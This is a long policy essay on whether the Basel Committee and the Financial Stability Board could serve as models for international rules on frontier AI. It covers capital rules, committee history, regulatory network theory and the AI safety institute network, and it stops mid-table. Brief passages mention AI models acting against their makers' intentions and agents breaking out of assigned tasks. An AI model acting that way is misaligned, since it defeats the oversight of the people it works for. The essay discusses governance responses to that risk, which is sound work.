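# The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board as Precedents for Quiet Transnational Rules on Frontier AI

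## The two committees, bank capital and the comparison with AI

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a forum in which 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions write standards for banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is newer and has a broader remit. The G20, a group of large economies, set it up in 2009 to monitor the whole financial system and coordinate the groups that write standards for its parts. Neither body can pass a law, fine a bank or overrule a government, but banks in most of the world operate under rules that began as texts from the two bodies. The public has mostly paid no attention. Since 2023 several writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether officials could bring the most powerful AI systems under common rules in a similar way.

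### Capital, and why a strict country loses business

The Basel Committee's best-known standards concern bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and creditors do. A bank's assets, mostly loans, always equal the sum of its debts and its capital. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100, funded by 95 of customers' deposits and 5 of shareholders' money. If some borrowers default, the losses reduce the shareholders' 5 first.

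| | Assets | Deposits | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any loss | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After a loss of 4 | 96 | 95 | 1 |
| After a loss of 6 | 94 | 95 | −1 |

A loss of 4 costs the shareholders most of their money, but the bank can still repay every depositor. After a loss of 6, the bank owns 94 and owes 95. The shareholders have nothing left, and the remaining loss of 1 falls on the depositors or, where the state insures deposits, on the insurance scheme. If the shareholders had put in 8 and the depositors 92, the same loss of 6 would have left 2 of capital and cost the depositors nothing.

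Capital is a form of funding, and the 5 in the example is already out on loan with the other 95. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in the Bank of England primer *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn against the common picture of capital as cash in a vault. A rule that requires more capital changes whose money is lost first when loans turn bad, but it does not lock money away.

Shareholders want a higher return than depositors because they take losses first, so capital costs a bank more than deposits do. Suppose depositors accept 2% a year and shareholders want 12%. A strict country requires capital equal to 10% of loans, and its neighbour requires 5%. To fund loans of 100, the strict country's bank pays 1.8 a year to depositors and 1.2 to shareholders, a total of 3.0. The neighbour's bank pays 1.9 and 0.6, a total of 2.5, so it can charge half a percentage point less on every loan. The real gap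 is probably smaller, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return, but even a small gap can lead big borrowers to use a bank across the border.

Business has now moved to banks that the strict country's supervisor does not oversee. The country's own banks lend to those foreign banks and trade with them, so they still suffer if one fails. The supervisor can relax its rule or persuade the neighbour to tighten its own. The Basel Committee writes in its account of its history that both concerns motivated the first capital accord, which was meant to make the international banking system more stable and to end the "competitive inequality" that came from different national requirements.

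Actual rules measure capital against risk-weighted assets, counting each asset at a percentage that reflects its risk. The Bank of England's *The bank capital framework* puts the right benchmark for the British system at around 13% of risk-weighted assets, counting only higher-quality capital. The Bank also wants banks to use the upper layers of their capital in a downturn so that they can absorb losses and keep lending.

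### Two bodies without legal power

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt failed. The committee first met in February 1975. Its membership has since grown beyond the Group of Ten to 28 jurisdictions, and the Polish financial supervisor KNF also lists eight observers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel, Switzerland, that central banks own and use, provides the secretariat. Most of the secretariat's professional staff are on temporary loan from member institutions.

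Section 3 of the Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the committee "does not possess any formal supranational authority" and that its decisions "do not have legal force". The committee relies instead on its members' commitments to put the standards into effect at home within the committee's timetable, to submit to reviews by other members, and to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". A standard binds a bank only once the bank's country has adopted it through its own rule-making. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written commitments between officials that no court can enforce until a country puts them into its own law.

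The capital standard has gone through three versions.

- July 1988, Basel I: the governors approve a minimum of 8% capital against risk-weighted assets, which banks must meet by the end of 1992.
- June 2004, Basel II: the committee publishes a revision that ties the requirement more closely to the risks each bank runs.
- December 2010, Basel III: the committee issues stricter standards after the financial crisis of 2007–09, and completes them in 2017.

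The Basel Committee published the final text of Basel I seven months after its consultative paper of December 1987, although its members had already been working towards common measures for several years. Basel II took almost six years to prepare.

According to the Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB*, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 founded a Financial Stability Forum in 1999, on the advice of Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank. During the financial crisis the G20's leaders asked for a larger membership and a stronger institutional basis, and the forum became the FSB in April 2009. Its members come from the G20 countries and from Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. They also include international institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the bodies that write standards for banking, insurance and securities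 markets, among them the Basel Committee. Finance ministries have seats on the FSB but not on the Basel Committee. The FSB's secretariat, like the Basel Committee's, works from the BIS building in Basel.

The FSB's legal position is hardly stronger than the committee's. Article 23 of the Financial Stability Board (2012) charter reads, in full: "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." In January 2013 the FSB became a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, which gave it a legal form but no power over its members. It has no treaty basis. On its website the Financial Stability Board describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure".

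Both bodies have influenced countries well beyond their membership, though how much is open to dispute. By the Basel Committee's account, virtually every country with active international banks introduced the 1988 accord. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, a study of the later accords, finds that adoption outside the committee has been "shallow and highly selective" in most countries. It attributes this partly to the standards' complexity, because developing countries in particular have to modify them heavily before they can use them in full.

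### The claim, and who has applied it to AI

Capital requirements have low salience in most years, meaning the public pays them little attention. Hardly anyone bases a vote on them, and the people who follow them closely tend to work for banks or bank supervisors. The experience of the two committees suggests that officials who deal directly with their counterparts abroad can write effective rules that hold across borders without mass politics (a popular movement, an election decided by the issue or a treaty that parliaments must ratify).

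"Effective" is the hardest requirement to meet here. Officials could agree on a text that every country adopts but that still fails to prevent the harm. People who think this happened in banking can cite its history since 1988.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. The comparison with bank capital is attractive because AI raises a problem similar to the one in the example of the two countries. A government that imposes costly safety tests on its own developers may worry that developers elsewhere will skip them and take the market, while the products and the effects of accidents still cross its border.

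*Scaling and Sustaining Standards* (2023), a case study of the Basel accords, makes the comparison in detail. Its author posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to choose the causes where money and work do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, funded the study to inform possible standards for AI and biosecurity. The study is an early one, and the version in circulation is dated 26 July 2023. Its author spent about six weeks on it, interviewed several people and called the result "fairly scrappy". The roughness shows in places, such as the summary's claim that the committee was formed in 1930, which is when the BIS was founded.

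Its main lesson is that agreement came from years of patient contact between officials. Several conditions helped. The founding countries held most of the world's banking capital, so a small group could settle the matter. They agreed that a banking crisis was worth preventing, and they knew what one looked like from recent experience. The United States wanted a common capital rule, partly out of concern about Japanese banks that operated under looser requirements, and had the influence to press for one. A permanent secretariat kept the messy process organized. The first accord was simple and later versions corrected it, which the author takes as evidence that a standard need not be right at first if its writers keep revising it.

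One of the lessons looks doubtful. The author holds that compliance takes little work once the committee has published a standard, because the members helped to write it and have already committed themselves. But the committee's own history describes a good deal of such work. Between 2012 and 2016 the committee reviewed how every member jurisdiction had implemented the risk-based capital rules, and many of them changed their domestic regulations during the reviews. An AI body that published standards but had no inspectors would resemble the committee before 2012.

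The author was also cautious about applying the precedent to AI, and labelled these views speculative. The author advised against prioritising Basel-like international standards in the near term, before there is far more agreement about the risks. Banking had a series of painful but survivable failures, and the author thought a standard for AI would probably do worse unless AI produced numerous early warnings of the same sort. Bank regulation is also a poor guide to dealing with people who want to use AI to do harm. And because consensus takes so long, standards can't be relied on to slow AI development. The author did see real value in adopting voluntary standards straight away, chiefly because they would bring together the people and machinery that later rules would need.

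*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the same month, with eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. It sketches four possible institutions. The first three are one each to assess the science, spread access to the technology and carry out safety research. The fourth, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", is the one that resembles the Basel Committee, because it would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they had done so.

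Ho and colleagues took their models for this fourth body from outside banking. They include the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. The model most like the Basel Committee is the Financial Action Task Force, which writes standards against money laundering and monitors whether countries follow them. Ho and colleagues observe that many states adopt its standards without being full members because they see an advantage in doing so. They take a stronger incentive from aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack the right certification. States could in principle refuse AI imports on similar grounds.

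The difficulties that Ho and colleagues list apply to any Basel-style plan. International standard-setting is slow, and in their words the models that were at the frontier a year earlier "are now both outdated and widely available". Basel II took six years to prepare, long enough for several generations of such models. States that compete over AI may not want to take part. A small club of like-minded countries could decide faster but would then find it harder to bring in other countries, including any whose companies also work at the frontier. Ho and colleagues leave open which arrangement would be both legitimate and effective.

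More recent writers have borrowed from the content of bank regulation as well as from its institutions. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, compares AI governance today with bank regulation before 2008. In both, he argues, finding a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and examining firms or models one at a time misses risks that build up across the sector. He draws on Basel III for a warning-and-response system that would cover the AI systems developers use inside their own companies. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, goes further and proposes capital requirements for AI developers in proportion to the risk that their models act against their makers' intentions. A bank's bad loans automatically reduce its own capital, but the damage from a misbehaving model falls on other people. The capital requirements would therefore work only if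 courts or regulators made developers pay for that damage.

The FSB has begun to deal with frontier AI itself. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the danger that such models pose to the financial system, above all through cyberattacks. He wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). He also warned that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for developing and releasing these models (PYMNTS, *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*). According to the FSB's press notice (Financial Stability Board, 2026), he asked governments to make safe release a priority, and the FSB is considering what it can do "within its mandate and expertise". That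 mandate is the main obstacle, because the FSB's national authorities can tell a bank how to protect itself against an AI-driven attack, but licensing AI models is not a central bank's job.

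## Who sits on the committee and how it agrees

Only central banks and authorities that directly supervise banks can join the Basel Committee. Thirteen jurisdictions, including India, Italy and Singapore, have one seat each, according to the Committee's *Organisation and governance* page. Fourteen, including China, have two, usually for a central bank and a supervisor. The United States has four because several federal agencies share supervision of its banks. Russia's central bank is still listed as a member, but the BIS has suspended its access to meetings.

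Each institution sends one senior official, typically its head of banking supervision or a deputy governor. Under the Basel Committee's charter, these officials should have "the authority to commit their institutions". They often run the department that will write the domestic version of the rule, whereas a diplomat negotiating a treaty usually has to take the text back to ministers, who may then need a vote in parliament.

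### From working group to governors

The full committee meets about three times a year, so its members' staff do most of the work between meetings. A permanent Policy and Standards Group leads on new standards, with support from working groups of experts from the member institutions. If supervisors suspect that banks hold too little capital against a type of loan, for example, a working group compares its members' rules, studies past losses on such loans and proposes new risk weights. The secretariat helps turn the proposal into a draft.

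Once the committee approves the draft for publication, anyone can comment on it. The committee must consult on standards, normally for 90 days, or 45 for a technical amendment. It publishes the responses unless a sender asks for confidentiality. Many come from banks and their trade associations.

For a major change, the committee also runs a quantitative impact study, in which national supervisors ask a sample of banks to recalculate their position under the draft rule. A bank with capital of 9 and risk-weighted assets of 100 has a capital ratio of 9%. If the draft raises its risk-weighted assets to 120, the ratio falls to 7.5%, and the bank needs 1.8 more capital to get back to 9%. The secretariat combines the results from all countries. The study helps the committee set the numbers, but it also lets each member see how much its own banks stand to lose.

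The committee decides by consensus. Its charter does not provide for voting, so members must negotiate until nobody objects. This gives a small country more influence than it would have if votes depended on the size of its banks, but it also lets any member hold out for a weaker text.

Major decisions go to the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, whose members are the superiors of the officials on the committee. The group also approves the charter and appoints the committee's chair for a three-year term, renewable once. In December 2010 the committee issued the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The committee later amended the rule, and CLMR's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision Endorses Amendments*, a notice from an Australian research centre, describes how the group then endorsed the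 changes as a minimum standard.

Under pressure, the usual order can change so that the committee agrees last. After the financial crisis, the governors and heads of supervision announced higher minimum capital ratios in September 2010, and G20 leaders endorsed the new standards in Seoul in November. The committee agreed to them only at its December meeting, according to its own history.

### Why the members can agree

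In the early 1970s, bank supervisors in different countries hardly knew one another. Peter Cooke, who chaired the committee from 1977 to 1988, described how this changed in a 1981 conference paper, *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory authorities* (Bank of England). At the committee's meetings, members learned one another's methods and heard how colleagues had dealt with troubled banks. Cooke thought the personal contacts were perhaps the most important result. When a bank with offices in several countries ran into difficulty, its supervisors already knew and trusted one another and could act quickly.

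Most of this happened in private. The fullest account from the archives is *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision: A History of the Early Years* (2011) by Charles Goodhart, a British economist who had special access to the committee's papers and interviewed many of its leading members. The book stops in 1997, before work on Basel II began. It covers the division of supervision between countries and general principles of good supervision as well as capital, which is useful because the committee is often treated as if it only set capital ratios. Both Goodhart and Cooke rely heavily on insiders, however, and Cooke chaired the committee he was describing.

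The members' similar jobs helped them agree. Supervisors in Tokyo and Ottawa both get the blame if a large bank fails, and both deal with bankers who want to hold less capital. National legislatures had also left many details of bank regulation to the members' agencies, so an official who accepted an idea in Basel could often act on it at home without a new law.

Consolidated supervision, which means judging a bank's capital and risks on its worldwide business, went through this process in the late 1970s. Without it, a bank could use a subsidiary in a lenient country to take on risks that its home supervisor never counted. An informal club of European supervisors, the Groupe de Contact, discussed the idea first, and the committee recommended it to the central bank governors in 1978. By 1981, without a treaty, Japan had extended its consolidation rules to banks' larger foreign subsidiaries,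 Switzerland had adopted the necessary provisions, and Britain expected its own system to be fully effective by the end of the year. West Germany was still preparing the legislation it needed.

Bank secrecy laws were a bigger obstacle to cooperation than unwillingness. They could stop a foreign office from giving information to its own head office, or one supervisor from passing it to another. Some countries also barred foreign supervisors from inspecting offices on their territory. In 1979 the European Community required its member states to permit such exchanges of information. Cooke reported that secrecy laws did little to hinder cooperation within the committee in practice, though they remained a problem elsewhere.

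The committee considered running an international early-warning system for banking problems but decided that this would duplicate national work. The national supervisor most concerned remained responsible for acting against a dangerous bank. Cooke wrote that the committee did not set out to harmonise national systems, although he hoped that some convergence would follow.

### The Concordat: who watches a foreign bank

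The committee's first big agreement, the 1975 Concordat, settled who should supervise a bank's offices abroad. If a German bank opens a branch in London, the branch is legally part of the German bank, which is liable for its debts. If it opens a subsidiary there, the subsidiary is a separate British company that the German bank owns. Before 1975, there were some foreign offices that neither country's supervisors thought they were responsible for. The failure of Herstatt had just shown that such gaps were dangerous.

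The Concordat made supervision a joint responsibility of the host country, where the foreign office is, and the home country, where the parent bank is. It then split the work by type of office and type of risk, including liquidity and solvency. A bank is liquid if it can make its payments as they fall due, and solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts.

| | Who watches liquidity | Who watches solvency |
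|---|---|---|
| Foreign branch | Mainly the host supervisor | Essentially the home supervisor |
| Foreign subsidiary | Mainly the host supervisor | Mainly the host supervisor, while the home supervisor takes account of the parent bank's exposure |

Host supervisors were given responsibility for liquidity because a foreign office has to manage its cash under local rules and practices. A branch has no separate capital to absorb its losses, so its solvency depends on the parent bank's. Subsidiaries were a harder case because a parent might be legally free to abandon a failing one, but supervisors expected it to feel morally committed to help. The home supervisor therefore had to consider what that help might cost the parent.

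Under the Concordat, no foreign bank office was to escape supervision, and that supervision had to satisfy both the home and host countries. Their supervisors were also supposed to share information and allow each other's inspections. In 1979 supervisors from about eighty countries discussed the Concordat at a conference in London and generally accepted it.

The Concordat deliberately left open which central bank should lend to a failing international bank. In 1981 Cooke conceded that its guidelines were "not fully implemented in practice and certainly not in law". The committee issued a revised version in 1983, after Banco Ambrosiano's Luxembourg company collapsed and neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for it. In 1992 the committee turned some of the principles into minimum standards.

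### Slaughter and Verdier on regulatory networks

The Basel Committee is a standard example of a regulatory network, a group of national regulators who deal directly with their foreign counterparts, without treaties or foreign ministries. The international law scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter made the best-known case for such networks in *A New World Order* (2004). She argues that a state acts abroad through its separate parts rather than as a single unit. Its regulators, judges and legislators each work with their counterparts in other countries to exchange information, help enforce one another's laws or bring their rules closer together.

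Slaughter sees networks of national officials as a way to get the international rules that cross-border problems need without creating a world government, which few people want. Officials in a network can cooperate while legal power stays in national hands. They also learn from one another, and those who care about their reputation among foreign colleagues have a reason to keep promises. Slaughter accepts that closed meetings raise questions of accountability, and she proposes principles to govern them.

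Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, disputed the optimistic account in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), which looks at cooperation in banking, securities and competition law. The officials in these networks answer to legislatures, ministers and interest groups at home, so he expects them to defend domestic interests abroad as a diplomat would. A network can work well when everyone gains from the same rule. When a rule costs one country's firms much more than another's, the network has few means of persuading that country to accept it, or of catching a country that agrees and then cheats. Treaty negotiators can offer the losing country a concession on some other subject, but bank supervisors can bargain only over bank supervision.

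Slaughter and Verdier disagree about how far shared professional views can outweigh domestic pressure once a rule has losers. The early record can't settle this, because the Concordat had few losers. Host supervisors were glad to have someone watch the parent bank, and home supervisors wanted information about its foreign offices. Consolidated supervision cost banks more, and countries adopted it unevenly. Capital ratios were a harder test, and the American worry about Japanese banks behind the 1988 accord fits Verdier's account better than Slaughter's. Committee members later agreed to adopt Basel II but did so on different timetables.

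Slaughter seems right about how supervisors come to trust one another and share methods, but Verdier better explains what happens when the impact study shows that one country's banks will bear the costs.

### The network of AI institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain created the first in 2023. According to the Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration*, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul in May 2024 that provided for a network of these institutes. It began work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government announcement lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan,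 Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Kenya also have seats on the Basel Committee. China, India and Brazil are on the Basel Committee but not in the AI network.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised in their founding mission statement to work towards "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". They have done this mainly through joint tests. The UK AI Security Institute dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

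In July 2025 the network published results from a third exercise, on agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The aim was to align the members' methods. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led those on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations. The British institute's list of participants includes all ten members except the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

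This resembles the Basel Committee's first years, when supervisors compared techniques and said they had no plan to harmonise them. But those supervisors had authority over banks in their own countries, and most of the AI network's members have no comparable authority over AI developers. The four most important jurisdictions have quite different arrangements.

| | Body | Work | Power over developers |
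|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Tests models and writes guidance | None; developers take part voluntarily |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Tests models, publishes research and advises security agencies | None; depends on access that companies grant |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models | Can obtain information and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines |
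| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Connects research institutions and represents them abroad | None; the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates public AI services |

The American centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department, has been renamed twice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the latest change to an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finished the resulting framework in August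 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The centre's October guidance on AI agents that break out of their assigned tasks is also voluntary, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

Its independence is also in doubt. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026). This is more troubling for anyone who wants a Basel-style body, because an official in that position would struggle to commit the centre to anything abroad when the real decision would be made elsewhere.

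Britain's institute has more money and staff than the American centre. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from 2026, puts its workforce at roughly 100 and its government funding at £360 million. The American centre was due to receive about $10 million that year. The funding figures cover different periods, but the gap is large. The British institute says it has found serious safety weaknesses in every leading model it has tested, and that companies have fixed some of them. In April it was the only non-American government body with access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

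That access depended on Washington. In the autumn the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give the institute new models before release. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. LBC credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Joint testing had gone smoothly while it required little sacrifice from anyone. Once the two governments' interests diverged, the testers needed a politician to get their access back, much as Verdier would have predicted.

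The EU is the exception within the network because its AI Act allows the Commission to require the maker of a general-purpose model to hand over documents, evaluate the model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. China splits the two roles between its association, which talks to foreign institutes, and the Cyberspace Administration, which requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. India, which has one of the largest AI markets, announced an institute in January 2025, but in the autumn of 2026 Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* reported that no Indian body was dedicated to testing models independently.

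### Does AI lack officials with the same mandate?

In an October 2026 article in IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that sets economic standards, argues that this unevenness makes Basel hard to copy. She had been asking who would be in charge if something went wrong with AI. In her view the Basel Committee works because its members have "roughly the same mandate and responsibilities", and AI has no equivalent group. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she writes that those ministries can't investigate or punish companies.

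Regulators in Brussels and Beijing do have such powers, though the point about ministries is otherwise fair. The more serious difficulty is that no American agency can license or block a frontier model, so an international committee of regulators formed today would have no suitable member for the American seat, which is the most important one.

Bank supervisors were also less alike at the start than the argument implies. Cooke described national systems with "different traditions", some relying on detailed statutes and others on informal arrangements, with only some examining banks thoroughly. Britain supplied the committee's first two chairs, yet the Bank of England supervised largely by custom until the Banking Act of 1979. Some of the similarity that now makes the committee work came from its meetings and the laws that followed them. This suggests that an AI network could start before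 all countries have identical regulators.

The Bank of England had informal authority because British banks needed its goodwill and lending. The AI Security Institute offers developers free expert testing and some credibility, which are valuable but easier to give up. Anthropic could suspend the institute's access to a model and still stay in business.

Members would also need to agree on which harms to prevent. Bank supervisors all want to prevent bank failures. In AI, an American security agency may care most about cyberattacks and weapons, while the AI Office must also protect fundamental rights and Chinese regulators police political content. The IPS Journal article calls for an international body that looks at AI's effects on people as well as at technical dangers, and criticises the UN Security Council for ignoring jobs and inequality. There are good reasons for that breadth, but it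 would make officials with matching responsibilities even harder to find.

A committee with a narrower task would need less similarity among its members. In October 2026 around 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The existing institutes already test these abilities, so they could help write the standards, but they could not make developers follow them. Basel gives some countries two seats, and an AI committee could do the same, seating a testing institute beside whichever agency has legal power.

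The IPS Journal article borrows two more ideas from the OECD's work against bribery. "Functional equivalence" accepts different national laws if they produce comparable results, which would help countries whose AI agencies have little in common. Country assessments also pass by consensus minus one, so a single government can't block criticism of itself.

A bill before the US Congress would fill the empty American seat with an intelligence service. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, for a 30-day review that the agency could extend once. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. The United States would then have an authority with real power over frontier models, but an intelligence service has strong reasons not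 to share what it learns with foreign regulators, least of all Chinese ones.

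## The capital ratio as a measurable safety rule

In 1988 bank supervisors from twelve countries needed a rule they could all apply, although their banks had different customers, accounting rules and legal systems. They chose a single ratio, requiring international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. An official in any of the twelve countries could check the ratio using a bank's accounts and the list of risk weights.

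### What four loans required under Basel I

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) set only four weights, 0, 20, 50 and 100%, plus a 10% weight that national supervisors could choose for some public borrowers. Suppose a bank makes four loans of 100 million each.

| Borrower | Weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
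| Rich-country government | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Rich-country bank | 20% | 20 million | 1.6 million |
| Home buyer, with the home as security | 50% | 50 million | 4 million |
| Company | 100% | 100 million | 8 million |

The bank could fund the government loan entirely with borrowed money, but its shareholders had to provide 8 million of the company loan. A "rich" country meant, roughly, a member of the OECD. The committee justified the lower weight for mortgages by citing their record of very low losses in most countries.

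The committee was able to agree on 8% partly because it let national supervisors decide some of what counted as capital. At least half had to be "tier 1", which is shareholders' equity and published reserves. For the rest, each supervisor could choose from a list of weaker items, such as unrealised gains on shares a bank had bought long ago. If a bank had paid 10 million for shares now worth 110 million, it could count 45 million of the 100 million gain. Footnotes in the accord record that one member wanted to count only the core items and another wanted the 50% weight to cover more kinds of property loan, but both signed. A ratio of 8% therefore meant slightly different things in different countries, though every country could set a stricter requirement for its own banks.

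### How banks moved risk to where the weights were low

The weights depended on the type of borrower and hardly at all on its financial health. Suppose a bank lends 100 million each to a sound company and a shaky one, and earns 1 million a year above its funding costs on the first loan and 3 million on the second. Each loan requires 8 million of capital. Before any defaults, the bank earns 12.5% on that capital from the sound company and 37.5% from the shaky one, so the rule gave banks a reason to drop their safest corporate customers.

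The rules had other oddities. A five-year loan to a bank in Turkey, an OECD member, required a fifth as much capital as a loan to even the soundest company. A promise to lend a company 100 million at any time over the next two years counted as a loan of 50 million and required 4 million of capital, but a promise lasting a year or less required none. So banks sold 364-day credit lines and renewed them every year.

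Securitisation was the most important technique. A bank pools loans and sells them to a separate company, which raises the money by selling investors claims on the borrowers' repayments. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, calculates the effect on mortgages in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019). A bank that lent 1,000 dollars to home buyers needed 40 dollars of capital. Once rules allowed credit ratings to determine the risk weight, a bank that held 1,000 dollars of highly rated securities backed by similar mortgages needed only 16 dollars, so 40 dollars of capital could support 2,500 dollars of securities.

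When the committee set the 50% weight, most mortgages went to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, many American lenders were making subprime loans to people with poor credit because they expected house prices to keep rising. Securities backed by these loans got the same high ratings, so banks could hold them with the same small amount of capital and earn more interest.

The accord had some good effects. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review for the committee, covered more than 130 research papers. The average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, and it rose most in countries that had started near or below 8%. Pressure from investors may explain part of the increase, but several studies found that firmly applied standards made weak banks rebuild their capital faster.

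The same review found that the ratio was becoming less meaningful at the largest banks. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about 200 billion dollars of non-mortgage securitised loans outstanding, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Jackson and colleagues noted that banks also had other reasons to securitise loans, and could not tell whether the accord had made banks take more risk overall because the data on risk were too poor.

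### Basel II: a formula in place of the table

The committee responded by trying to bring the weights closer to the real risks. Under Basel II, banks with approved internal models could estimate how likely each borrower was to default and put the estimate into a formula that the committee supplied. For a loan to a large company, the formula is:

$$K = LGD \times \left[ N\left( \frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R} \times G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}} \right) - PD \right] \times MA$$

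- *K* is the capital needed, as a share of the loan.
- *PD*, the probability of default, is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
- *LGD*, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if that happens.
- *R* measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. For large companies it is about 0.12 + 0.12 × *e*^(−50 × *PD*), so it falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest.
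- *N* is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve of statistics, which turns a score into a probability. *G* is its inverse and turns a probability into a score.
- 0.999 sets the severity of the bad year. Losses should exceed the capital in only one year in a thousand.
- *MA* is an adjustment for the length of the loan, because a long loan has more time to go wrong.

The fraction inside *N* converts an ordinary year's default rate into the rate for a terrible year. The formula then subtracts *PD* because a bank should cover expected losses with interest income and provisions, and keep capital for unexpected ones.

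Suppose a bank lends 100 million for two and a half years to a company with a 1% chance of default. If the company defaults, the bank expects to lose 45% of the loan.

1. *R* is 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.607, or about 0.193. Its square root is 0.439, and the square root of 1 − *R* is 0.898.
2. *G*(0.01) is −2.326 and *G*(0.999) is 3.090. The fraction is (−2.326 + 0.439 × 3.090) ÷ 0.898, or −1.079.
3. *N*(−1.079) is 14.0%. In the terrible year, 14 such companies in 100 default instead of one.
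4. Subtracting the expected 1% leaves 13.0%. Multiplying by the 45% loss gives 5.9%.
5. The maturity adjustment for this loan is 1.26, so *K* is 7.4%, and the bank needs 7.4 million of capital.

Basel I would have required 8 million. The difference is small here but large for other borrowers, as the same calculation shows when only the estimate of *PD* changes. (The committee later added 6% to the results, which the figures leave out.)

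| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Capital for a loan of 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| 0.5% | 5.6 million |
| 1% | 7.4 million |
| 5% | 12.0 million |

Basel II therefore removed much of the incentive to replace loans to sound companies with loans to shaky ones. But it gave banks a new incentive to understate risk, because each bank supplied the most important number itself. A bank that persuaded its supervisor that a company's chance of default was 0.5% instead of 1% needed 1.8 million less capital for this loan, though the loan was no safer. An outsider could no longer check the ratio with a list and the published accounts, and had to trust the model or examine it. When supervisors later compared banks' models, the results varied far more than they liked.

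A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2017) describes the history of capital rules as a cycle in which each set led banks to find new ways around it, which led to the next set.

### What Basel III added

After the 2007–09 crisis, the Basel Committee kept the risk weights but stopped relying on them alone. The committee explains in its history that banks had entered the crisis with too much borrowing and too little cash, and that investors had lost faith in the capital ratios banks reported.

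| Addition | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better capital | Ordinary shares and retained profits worth at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, up from 2% | Much of what had counted as capital did not absorb losses while a bank was still open |
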